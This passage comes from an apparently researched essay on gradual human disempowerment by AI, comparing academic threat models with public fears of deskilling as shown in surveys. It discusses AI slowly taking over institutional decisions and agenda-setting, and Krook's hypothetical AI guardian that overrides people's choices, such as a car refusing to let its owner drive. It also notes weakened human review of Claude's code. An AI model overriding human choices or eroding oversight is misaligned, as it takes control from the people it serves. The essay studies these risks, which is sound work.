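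Serfs, factory workers and colonised peoples all gained power from rulers who had shut them out, which gives some reason to doubt the thesis. But these precedents are less reassuring than they look, because the rulers usually needed those people's work or cooperation, and according to the thesis that need would disappear.

*The enrichment paradox*, the mathematical model of fading skills described earlier, illustrates how a change could become one-way. Over a wide range of AI capability, populations with the same AI stay skilled or dependent according to how they started. Crises helped preserve skill in one set of simulations with very capable AI. Human ability fell to about 10% of its maximum without crises, but levelled off at about 60% with a crisis rate of 15%, presumably because people had to practise. Dependence might therefore be hardest to escape if the machines hardly ever fail.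 The model covers only skill, though, and people could regain a skill without regaining political influence.

### A guardian for the human race

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* is closer to *WALL-E*, which Krook cites. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that acts in people's interests and makes decisions so much better than they do that anyone who ignores it ends up worse off. Most people obey it rather than insist on their freedom, institutions come to prefer its decisions to human ones, and people gradually lose the ability to choose for themselves through disuse.

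Krook uses driving as an example, citing a study in which Waymo's driverless cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If machines are that much safer, it becomes hard to justify letting people drive at all. A car designed to prevent harm might then refuse to let you drive to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. That restriction wouldn't seem outrageous by itself, but Krook sees no clear place to draw the line once machines are also better at medicine or law.

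Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of someone's money and personal decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 while still touring, so her case illustrates lost authority better than lost ability. Her conservatorship ended partly because she could appeal to a judge. If an AI were the guardian of all humanity, there might be no independent judge to appeal to.

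Krook assumes both that nothing can make up for lost autonomy and that the AI serves people's best interests. These assumptions are in tension, because if autonomy matters that much, an AI that served people's interests would protect it, like Russell's machine that sometimes refuses to help. It might warn the driver about the rain and leave the decision to them. Krook's future seems to require either an AI with too narrow an idea of what is good for people, or people who keep choosing convenience over a freedom they value more. People choose convenience this way often enough for Krook's scenario to be worth taking seriously.

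### Small harms and a final shock

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could also cause one gradually, as many smaller harms accumulate and weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it might once have survived.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Pervasive surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs appeared, partly because AI systems maintain themselves.

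Kasirzadeh uses ideas from the study of complex systems to explain how such harms could combine. When one power station fails, the extra load can knock out others. Trouble can spread between the economy, politics and the military in a similar way. Some harms also reinforce themselves. A government that watches its citizens more closely provokes resistance, and it responds with more surveillance.

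Deskilling isn't one of the main harms in this scenario, but it would fit easily, as the earlier example of the retired grid engineers suggests. It would also help explain why society couldn't recover, which is the hardest part of the account. European countries rebuilt after two world wars, but they still had plenty of people who knew how to lay bricks, grow food and run a railway.

Kasirzadeh's path would have different warning signs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Society should become visibly more fragile, with more cyberattacks, unemployment and distrust. Under gradual disempowerment, the economy could grow faster than ever while people lost their say in it.

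### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that both accounts leave out the same step, in which people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. The only feedback they include makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks the loss of jobs and freedom would also provoke protest, new laws and perhaps revolt, which would slow or redirect AI.

The historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. More recent ones include the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes against AI development, and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also cites psychological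 research on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone is taking away.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and might cushion job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore thinks a uniform worldwide loss of influence is unlikely, and he expects AI's progress to branch, stall and sometimes reverse. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, so a warning about disempowerment could help prevent it.

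Jedlička accepts that the outcome could still be bad. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might form a powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the new order against those it has pushed out. A failed revolt could strengthen the people in power for decades or permanently. Disempowerment might also continue for a long time, much as its theorists expect, before any unrest interrupts it.

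Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Their argument also suggests a broader obstacle, since resistance works best when those resisting can withhold something. Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them, while the Luddites lost because mill owners could replace them. If AI makes people unnecessary, strikes will lose their force when people have the most reason to strike.

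This argument is a good answer to the idea that people will rebel once they have lost everything, but it doesn't rule out earlier resistance, and a gradual process leaves years for that. Early resistance depends mainly on whether the loss hurts people while their work still matters. The Luddites were angry because they were losing their livelihoods. Someone who gets cheap services, good entertainment and a monthly payment from the state may see little to rebel against.

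### Would the owners stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own companies, land and data centres. AI advisers could invest for them as well as any AI could invest for itself, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Since few people own much, Davidson thinks power could become highly concentrated. But a small group of owners and officials would still hold that power, so humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost control.

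The objection assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Davidson grants that everyone could lose power even then, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that property is secure only while the state enforces it, so people without wages would depend more on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Someone responding on Kulveit's behalf then argued more convincingly that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. A population that lived on dividends and benefits would be in the pensioner's position.

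They also disagreed about whether people with official power would keep real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks that presidents and chief executives could likewise end up approving whatever their institution's AI proposes. Another participant objected that the English kings' loss of power resembled a violent takeover more than a slow drift. Rebels beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid being killed.

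Kulveit's question about whom a government's AI should obey is harder to answer. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may become a formality. If it serves the president personally, the president could become a dictator. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. This would help, but governments may not want citizens to have AIs that could organise serious opposition.

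Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would keep competing to the point of ruin despite warnings from truthful AI advisers. But decades of clear scientific warnings about climate change haven't produced enough action, although that problem requires many more parties to cooperate. Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then AI takes over. Leaders who refused could lose out to those who accepted.

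Davidson seems right that the thesis explains ordinary people's loss of influence better than their rulers'. Most people would hardly notice whether their rulers had lost influence too, since either way they would live with decisions they couldn't influence. But the difference matters for prevention, because limits on how much AI any one person or company may control would help against concentrated power and do much less against a gradual process in which AI's owners also lost influence.

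Davidson would also leave much of the work on this problem for later, because people will understand a gradual danger better once it starts, and more advanced AI could help them respond. This makes sense only if people can still reverse the change by the time they understand it.

### Measuring influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to tell whether people are losing influence. They model which groups can settle a decision if their members agree, and call these groups decisive coalitions.

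Humans can lose influence over decisions even if none of them leaves the group that makes them. On a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three can settle a question. If four AI systems join with one vote each, a majority becomes five out of nine. The humans can then win by themselves only if they are unanimous, while the AI systems need just one human on their side.

The humans would also lose influence if the committee had fewer human members, or if an AI system chose which proposals the committee considered. AI control of the agenda is especially hard to detect because the committee would keep the same members and voting rules.

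Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. In the end state of their model, a single smallest group decides everything. Its membership matters as much as its size, because the group could consist entirely of people, which would be the concentration of power that Davidson expects. They also recommend considering a minimum level of human participation in areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure, and checking whether organisations could return to human decision-making.

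A human vote offers little protection if the voter can't judge the proposal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the bottleneck in an AI economy. Machines can keep producing more, but people's capacity to check the work is hard to expand and may shrink as apprenticeships disappear. Without shared systems for checking and proper liability for harm, the paper predicts a "Hollow Economy", in which measured economic activity soars and human control is mostly nominal. It proposes using AI to give people simulated practice to replace the experience they used to get from junior jobs.

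### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

AI is already replacing human participation at Anthropic. Engineers wrote the company's code themselves a few years ago, and Claude now writes most of it.

People can evidently hand over skilled work to AI within a few years. Anthropic's staff did so even though they know AI's faults better than most people. But the share of code written by AI is a crude measure, because it leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

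None of this shows that people at Anthropic have lost influence. Engineers can still tell Claude what to build and review the result, just as an architect decides what a building looks like without laying the bricks. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish between who does the work and who can settle a decision, and Claude's share of the code measures only the first.

Supervision may be weaker than it sounds, though. An AI system can write code much faster than an engineer can read it, so much of the code is probably checked less carefully, or by another AI system. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI fell behind the others most at finding errors, although they were learning an unfamiliar tool and Anthropic's engineers mostly aren't. The company could in principle go back to writing code by hand, but its competitors could keep using AI.

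It would be more informative to know how often reviewers reject Claude's work, how many serious errors they miss, whether Anthropic could operate for a month without Claude, and how much bargaining power its engineers have. If all the engineers had walked out in 2024, most of the company's coding would presumably have stopped. If a walkout today would barely slow the coding down, they have lost the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues think has protected people until now, even if the company still pays them well.

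## How does the public picture differ from the academic one?

Most people who worry that AI will make humans helpless describe a loss of ability, while the academic work on gradual disempowerment is about a loss of influence. Either loss can happen alone, though each makes the other more likely. Someone who can't write an email without a chatbot may still have a vote, a house and an employer who needs them. An engineer may still write excellent code but have lost influence because a walkout wouldn't slow the company down. AI experts don't all hold the academic view. When University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most, more of them wrote about losing skills than about disempowerment.

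### Five differences

The table compares what people tend to say in interviews and surveys with the theory of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues.

| | Public picture | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Skills and the will to think | Influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| What drives it | Convenience and laziness | Competition between companies and between countries |
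| Whether people consent | Yes, often with some guilt | To some of the steps, but not to the result |
| Whether the machines stay benevolent | Usually, since they go on helping | They needn't be hostile, but they needn't serve ordinary people either |
| What would prevent it | Practice and self-restraint | Changes to institutions |

Both columns simplify the views they describe. Many people also feel that they have no say over AI, but they seldom connect this with their skills. And some academics are closer to the public view. Joshua Krook, for example, describes a well-meaning AI guardian that leaves people unable to choose for themselves.

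People who call themselves lazy for using AI may be underestimating competition, because they notice themselves opening the chatbot but not why their deadlines got shorter. A student who writes an essay without AI loses an evening, but a translator who works without it may lose her clients to competitors who charge a third as much.

Consent is also less simple than it appears in the public picture. A bank's managers agree to buy an AI system, and its customers agree to lower fees, but the analyst who loses a job as a result agreed to neither. Other people may go along with AI without ever making a decision about it, and they can hardly consent to an arrangement they haven't noticed. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), Elon University asked technology experts how people would cope as AI took a larger part in their lives. Many expected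 people to accept its influence passively and therefore to see no need for resilience. In an earlier collection of expert views, Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the forecaster Paul Saffo warned that those who manage AI would allow people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity".

Saffo's warning also differs from both columns on benevolence, because the danger comes from the people who run the machines. In the public picture, the machine does what its user asks, and the user grows weaker. In the academic one, a bank's AI can serve the bank perfectly while former staff lose any means of influencing the bank.

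Losing skills and losing influence call for different remedies. Doing sums in your head may keep you good at arithmetic, but it won't make an employer need you. Giving everyone shares in AI companies might protect their influence, but children would still need to learn to write. Anderson and Rainie's experts mostly wanted institutions to act first, because they thought individual "grit" would not be enough. Their suggestions for governments included enforceable limits on AI, independent safety audits before release, and taxes that discourage companies from replacing people. Their advice for individuals included exercising their minds and asking other people about important choices.

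One of their suggestions, that employers ban AI from some areas of work, belongs under both headings because an institution would make sure that people practised. Self-restraint alone may not be enough, since some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers used AI even when told not to.

### Skills without influence, and influence without skills

| | People keep their influence | People lose their influence |
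|---|---|---|
| **People keep their skills** | Hollywood writers who can still write a script and won limits on AI by striking | Bank analysts whose employer replaces them with cheaper AI |
| **People lose their skills** | Citizens who can't do the machines' work but own them through a public fund and can vote out the government | The passengers on the Axiom in *WALL-E* |

Suppose a bank employs 200 analysts to decide which companies deserve a loan, then replaces them all with an AI system that does the job for a tenth of the cost. The analysts are as skilled as before, but they can no longer threaten to strike, and nobody at the bank has to listen if they think its new lending policy is reckless. More training would do little for them, since they lost their jobs over price and the AI needn't be any better than they are.

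The citizens with the public fund are in the opposite position. They have forgotten how to assess a loan, run a power grid or draft a law, but they own the companies that do these things and can dismiss the people in charge. Similarly, few Germans could run a nuclear power station, but the governments they elected closed all of the country's stations. Tom Davidson's reply to the theory of gradual disempowerment also relies on the possibility that people without useful work could keep control as owners and voters.

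German voters, however, could ask engineers who understood nuclear power and didn't all agree. If nobody in a country has the relevant skills, voters have to ask an AI whether the AI is doing a good job. They could compare systems from rival companies, which would help if those systems didn't share faults. Control without skills therefore requires advice that people have good reason to trust, and it is probably the least stable of the four positions.

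A society can also occupy several cells at once. The analysts, for example, lose their influence while the bank's shareholders gain some.

So citizens could lose their say in how their country is run while keeping all their abilities, or forget how everything works while the country remains a democracy.

### How each loss can cause the other

Losing skills weakens people's influence in two ways. First, it makes it harder for them to refuse AI. Nurses can threaten to switch off an AI system that puts patients at risk only if they can run the ward without it. Otherwise, they have to accept the system or close the ward.

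The second concerns judgement. People who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one tend to approve whatever the AI suggests, even if they have the right to reject it. Shen and Tamkin's results on finding errors give this some support, but nobody has followed an official or a manager for long enough to see whether they lose authority as they lose skill.

People who lose influence can also lose their skills as a result. The analysts lose their influence in a day, then lose their skills, perhaps over several years, as they take other work and stop practising. Meanwhile, the bank stops hiring trainees and universities drop courses that don't lead to jobs. After a generation, there may be nobody left who could check the bank's lending. A government funded by AI companies would also have less reason to pay for good schools, though the evidence for this is limited.

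The slower loss might be reversible for a few years after the dismissals, because the bank could rehire people who know the work, and a regulator could require it to keep some of them. Once they have retired, people would have to be trained before humans could control lending again, and the AI might be the only one able to teach them.

### Where the two pictures meet

The two pictures resemble each other more than they resemble *Terminator*, the film many students in Budapest thought of first. In both, people gradually reach a bad result through choices that look reasonable at the time, and this can happen without a machine that hates people or wants power.

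For example, a hospital might let AI write up doctors' notes, because the doctors are exhausted and the notes are dull. Then it might let AI suggest diagnoses, because it catches some that the doctors miss. Later it might stop requiring a doctor to confirm the simple ones, since the doctors almost never disagree with the AI. Each decision would be hard to object to. By the end, though, the doctors may have lost the practice they need to diagnose well, along with the authority to do it.

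This makes both accounts hard to test. If nothing terrible happens in the next ten years, people who hold either view can say the process hasn't gone far enough yet. Researchers can test individual steps, such as whether students learn less with a chatbot, but each step could be real without leading to the next.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out what experts think of these two dangers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their minds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks over up to three rounds.

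Two of the 24 resemble the fears compared here, but neither matches exactly. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers dependence, but also emotional attachment to AI and misplaced trust in it during emergencies. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions, feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". Because it combines lost influence with lost ability, an expert who rated it highly could have been worried about either.

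For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Overreliance came 20th of the 24 risks for severity. Loss of agency wasn't in the top five, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

Even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and gave five of them more than 10%. Overreliance and loss of agency weren't among those five, so the average estimate for each was between about 5% and 10%. The experts expected all 24 risks to cause worse harm without new precautions.

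The experts' 5% to 10% estimates for 2030 cover much more than a *WALL-E* future. "Catastrophic" included any loss of more than $100 billion, so a long series of expensive mistakes by trusted AI systems would qualify, even if people recovered from it. The experts' comments suggest that many had accidents and injuries in mind. One mentioned lawyers who submitted briefs containing cases that AI had made up. Another expected more suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support.

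The scale also had no obvious place for enfeeblement. MIT FutureTech, which helped run the study, lists its ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy, but not loss of skills. An expert who thought children would grow up unable to reason would have had to record this as harm to human rights or democracy. The five-year period was also too short for a generation to grow up.

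Overreliance ranked much higher, at eighth, when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have responded to a familiar danger outside their own field, or cared about harms that the scale didn't capture. The second explanation seems plausible for a risk that includes losing one's independence, but the study can't show which is right.

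The written comments show disagreements that are not visible in the rankings. One expert described overreliance as something that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and thought it extremely hard to reverse once institutions had adopted it. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of AI agents but depend on them too much to switch them off. That expert suspected that the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years, even if the outcomes came later.

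The experts also disagreed about who should act. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without precautions and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment, but still held individual users primarily responsible. Another held developers primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much people get to decide. Across the 24 risks, the panel gave most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers, governments and regulators, and at most a moderate share to users. In interviews, by contrast, people more often blame the user's laziness.

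The experts were more worried about concentrated power, where some people gain the influence that most people lose. They gave it an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome without new precautions, and 23.5% of them named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. This worry is closer to Davidson's view than to the fear that all of humanity could lose control, although Saeri and colleagues cite gradual disempowerment to help explain why such risks persist. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for problems like this, and suggests competition policy and protection for workers.

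People who study AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and 79% of the panelists came from Europe or North America.

### What AI researchers write in their own words

A broader group of AI researchers seldom mentioned either danger. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and an answer could fall into more than one category.

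The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, deskilling in 2.3% (roughly 86) and disempowerment in 1.0% (roughly 37). One researcher wrote, "I may become lazy and lose some parts of my skills", which a member of the public could easily have said in an interview.

Other categories are related to the two fears. Overuse (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%) are partly about relying on AI too much, though the sample answer for overuse is about people using AI where it makes no sense, which is a different problem. Two more categories relate to influence: 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power, and 1.9% mentioned too little human oversight of AI's decisions. With these categories included, the researchers worried about influence almost as often as about ability.

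The American public seems more worried about lost ability than the people in the London survey. About 13% of all American adults gave answers about dependence or laziness in Pew's survey, while deskilling, overuse and uncritical use together made up at most 8.6% of answers in the London survey. The surveys used different questions and categories, so the exact gap means little. But most people who build or study AI clearly don't share the theory of gradual disempowerment, or at least don't think of it first.

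Karanam emphasises that nearly a quarter of the answers were about how people use AI after its release. Few of these respondents said which uses they meant, so some answers in the vague category of "misuse" may also have been about dependence.

### Experts who put loss of agency first

The technology experts who answered Elon University's questions gave the subject much more weight, and loss of human agency was their greatest worry. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 people in technology, business, government and academia, and 386 responded between December 2025 and February 2026. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the questions were about how people would cope with a greater role for AI, which invites answers about agency.

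Of these experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years. More than half (56%) thought that once AI became significantly more advanced, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The 56% doesn't show how many expect people to lose control, because "influence" could mean as little as a music app affecting what people listen to.

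Their description of lost agency includes both losses in the two-by-two table. They feared that people would lose the ability to weigh options for themselves and would have no meaningful way to contest a decision about a job, a loan or medical treatment. Many also expected people to trust AI too much because it sounds fluent and confident, and because people like to hand off difficult thinking. That resembles the public's explanation, although these experts also blamed companies for designing AI to exploit the tendency.

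Roger Spitz thinks the existential danger may come from "superstupidity", in which humans rely on systems they don't understand, and he calls the comedy *Idiocracy* prophetic. But Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy, thinks people are remarkably good at coping and expects the change to be "our finest moment".

The others were almost evenly divided, with 45% expecting people to show little or no resilience and about half expecting them to be somewhat or very resilient. Only 31% expected people to be more dissatisfied than satisfied with AI by then, while 33% expected the reverse and 33% expected equal amounts of both. A person can therefore expect people to lose much of their agency without expecting them to be unhappy about it.

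## Do people see it as a catastrophe or as a decline?

Most people who worry about depending on AI seem to see it as a serious decline rather than a catastrophe, but researchers have rarely asked them directly, so the evidence comes from their answers to other questions. Someone who thinks dependence would be a catastrophe should be more likely to name it as a way humanity could end, to rate it about as badly as a war, to doubt that people could recover from it, and to want governments to prevent it.

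Each test can mislead on its own. For example, many people think a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but have never written to a politician about it.

### How people expect humanity to end

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It got usable answers from 1,452 people and weighted them to match the adult population. A language model sorted the answers into 20 categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

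About 9% named AI or robots. The table compares their answers with two surveys by the polling company YouGov, which let people choose up to three causes from a list. Rethink Priorities cites the British survey, and the American one comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Cause of extinction | Britain 2024, own words | Britain 2023, from a list | United States 2025, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
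| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Nearly twice as many British people chose AI from a list as named it unprompted. The list may have reminded them of it, but Rethink Priorities also suggests that some people think of AI and leave it out for fear of looking silly. If so, people would be even more reluctant to mention helplessness, since writing that humanity will die out because life became too convenient probably feels sillier than writing "AI".

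None of the 20 categories was about dependence, so answers about it could have ended up in several of them. The answer "AI" doesn't specify how AI would do harm. Someone who wrote it might have been thinking of killer robots, or of a population that starves when its machines break down. "We rely on technology too much" would belong under technology in general, and "people getting too stupid to survive" probably under "other".

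The question asked about causes of extinction, so it also excluded much of the fear. Someone who expects humans to live on for thousands of years, comfortable and helpless like the passengers in *WALL-E*, would have no reason to mention dependence on AI. Only the version in which the machines fail and people can no longer feed themselves clearly fits the question. Few people can have named dependence on AI as a cause of extinction, but that is a much narrower belief than thinking it would be a catastrophe.

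No published survey of the public seems to have asked people who name AI as something that could end humanity how that would happen. Pew did put dependence and loss of control in separate categories when it sorted open-ended answers about AI's risks, but it had asked why AI was risky for society, not how it could end humanity.

### Polls about AI and the end of humanity

Other pollsters have asked directly whether technology or AI will end humanity, again without asking how. In February and March 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,177 American citizens about technology in general. Of these, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 45% were not. By comparison, 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development.

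At least 38% of Americans must therefore worry about children's development without saying they worry about the end of the human race. That fits the idea that people see the weakening of children as a serious but limited harm. But "technology" includes phones and social media, and a parent worried about children's development may be thinking of sleep or friendships.

The share of people who expect AI to end humanity varies a lot between polls. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In another poll, which Android Central reported, 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to "destroy humanity", and 63% thought humans were likely to lose the ability to control it.

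The wording may explain part of the gap between 27% and 53%. Extinction means that everyone dies, but a respondent could think AI will destroy humanity by destroying what makes life human. If some people read the question that way, the 53% would include a few who fear a future like *WALL-E*, though nobody seems to have checked how respondents read it.

People can also doubt that AI will cause extinction and still worry about it. When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, 59% agreed with it. In a follow-up about why people disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, but some of them thought it might pose other risks. Someone with that view could strongly fear dependence and still count as unconcerned in a poll about extinction.

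In interviews in New York, Berlin and Singapore, Beacock and colleagues found that people often paired a fear about AI's effect on themselves, such as losing mental sharpness, with a fear about its effect on society. The social fears included loneliness, lost jobs and sometimes extinction. The interviews suggest that people who worry about both dependence and extinction usually treat them as separate dangers, one to the individual and the other to the species, and rarely describe how dependence might lead to extinction.

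### Negligible, major or catastrophic

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, by Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), is the most promising study for the second test. In October 2023 they surveyed about 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts on 18 possible harms from advanced AI. Participants estimated the chance that each harm would happen within a decade or two, then rated its impact on society on a slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

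The voters thought the harms were more likely and would be more damaging than the experts did, but the two groups largely agreed about which harms were worst. Both put extinction, civilisational collapse and rule by AI among the least likely and most damaging outcomes. They rated economic harms and accidents as moderately likely and moderately damaging.

None of the 18 harms was about losing skills or becoming helpless. The closest was "knowledge deterioration", in which society can no longer tell which information is reliable, for instance because people rely on AI too much and believe it blindly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classed this as an accident, and both voters and experts found accidents moderately damaging overall.

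That is weak evidence that people see dependence as a decline, because the wording changed between the two parts of the question. The part about likelihood described a "collective inability" to know what is true, which would leave a society hardly able to run a hospital. The part about impact described a much milder "gradual distortion of knowledge", and a society might manage with that as well as people do today.

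Voters who expected great damage from a collapse of reliable information also tended to expect it from cyberattacks and financial crises. Ratings of civilisational collapse correlated more strongly with ratings of extinction and an AI takeover of government. Voters therefore seem to group the collapse of reliable information, the harm closest to dependence, with severe disruptions that societies have survived before.

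Two of the catastrophes were more closely related to dependence than their names suggest. One was civilisational collapse, for which the example was that AI might automate the production and distribution of food, after which people would lose control of the supply and starve. This is much like Forster's story about the Machine, and no other example in these surveys comes as close to describing how dependence could lead to disaster. Both groups rated the class of harms that includes it as very damaging. But because the example included mass famine, the ratings don't show how bad people think dependence would be without a collapse.

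The other was "dystopia", in which AI replaces the world's governments with one that most of humanity finds unacceptable. The passengers on the Axiom in WALL-E accept their government, so this definition doesn't cover them. A voter who feared contented helplessness couldn't have recorded that fear in this survey, even though "catastrophic" was one of the answers.

### Lazy, lonely or destroyed

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about something closer to dependence in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a survey of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time. They judged how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The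 researchers converted the answers to scores between −100 and 100.

| In ten years, AI… | Likely: public | Likely: experts | Personal risk: public | Good or bad: public | Good or bad: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes society lazy | 27 | −4 | 38 | −36 | −27 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 | 40 | −44 | −48 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | −46 | −51 |
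| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | −43 | −81 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | −51 | −67 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | −66 | −92 |

The public expected a lazy society but didn't expect AI to destroy humanity. They also thought a lazy society would be worse than most other developments, which averaged −20. This fits the earlier evidence that people see dependence as a real and fairly near problem.

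The public's scores for how bad each outcome would be are much stranger, with a lazy society at −36 and the destruction of humanity at −43. The scores are so close that the public might seem to consider laziness almost as bad as the destruction of humanity. The experts put the two 53 points apart.

But the public also rated loneliness as badly as the destruction of humanity, and being watched in private as worse. Few people can really believe that. Respondents rated 15 statements on several scales in a survey that typically took under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such answers capture quick emotional reactions more than careful thought. Some people may have rated the destruction of humanity mildly because they didn't take it seriously, even though they were told to assume it would happen.

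So the small gap isn't good evidence that the public sees dependence as a catastrophe. If people give loneliness and the end of humanity almost the same rating on a scale, the scale can't show which of the two they think helplessness is closer to. "Lazy" also understates the condition of the passengers in *WALL-E*, and people who couldn't manage without machines might still work very hard.

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their scores are less certain than they look. However, the larger panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed also ranked overreliance low for severity.

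### A deep change for better and worse

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked more directly about the loss of ability. In July 2025 it surveyed 1,005 American adults about how life with AI would change people by 2035. About half (52%) expected deep or revolutionary change in people's abilities and behaviour.

Respondents were pessimistic about most of the abilities on the list. For individual agency, defined in the survey as the ability to act independently in the world, 49% expected more harm than good and 11% expected more good than harm. The figures were 53% and 14% for the ability and willingness to think deeply, and 48% and 16% for making decisions and solving problems.

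However, when the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about the overall change in what it means to be human, only 25% expected it to be mostly for the worse. Another 41% expected roughly as much good as bad, 9% expected mostly good changes, and 20% didn't know.

This is some of the best evidence that people see a decline rather than a catastrophe, because people don't usually describe a catastrophe as having fairly equal advantages and disadvantages. Many people must expect human independence to suffer without expecting the overall change to be mostly bad. They may think something else will make up for it, such as better medicine or less drudgery.

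The survey has two limits, though. It covered only the ten years to 2035, when a generation that never learned to manage without AI would still be at school. It also let people say whether the change in each ability would be good or bad but not how large it would be, so someone who expected people to become slightly less independent gave the same answer as someone who expected them to become helpless.

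### Could people recover?

The third test matters most for whether dependence would be an existential catastrophe, because only a permanent loss counts as one. No published survey seems to have asked the public directly whether a society dependent on AI could learn to manage without it.

One question that researchers often use mentions permanence. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used an adapted version of the question. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend and probably weren't typical of the public.

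Neither result shows what people think about recovery. The question defines disempowerment as permanent, so nobody could answer that it would happen and then end. It also combines disempowerment with extinction, so a person who thought AI would probably leave humans alive but powerless would give the same answer as one who thought it would probably kill everyone.

In its 2025 survey, YouGov asked Americans how much harder daily life outside work would be without AI. About half (51%) thought it would make no difference, 13% thought life would be harder, and 18% thought it would be easier. Among people with jobs, 15% thought their work would be harder to do effectively without AI, and 18% thought it would be easier.

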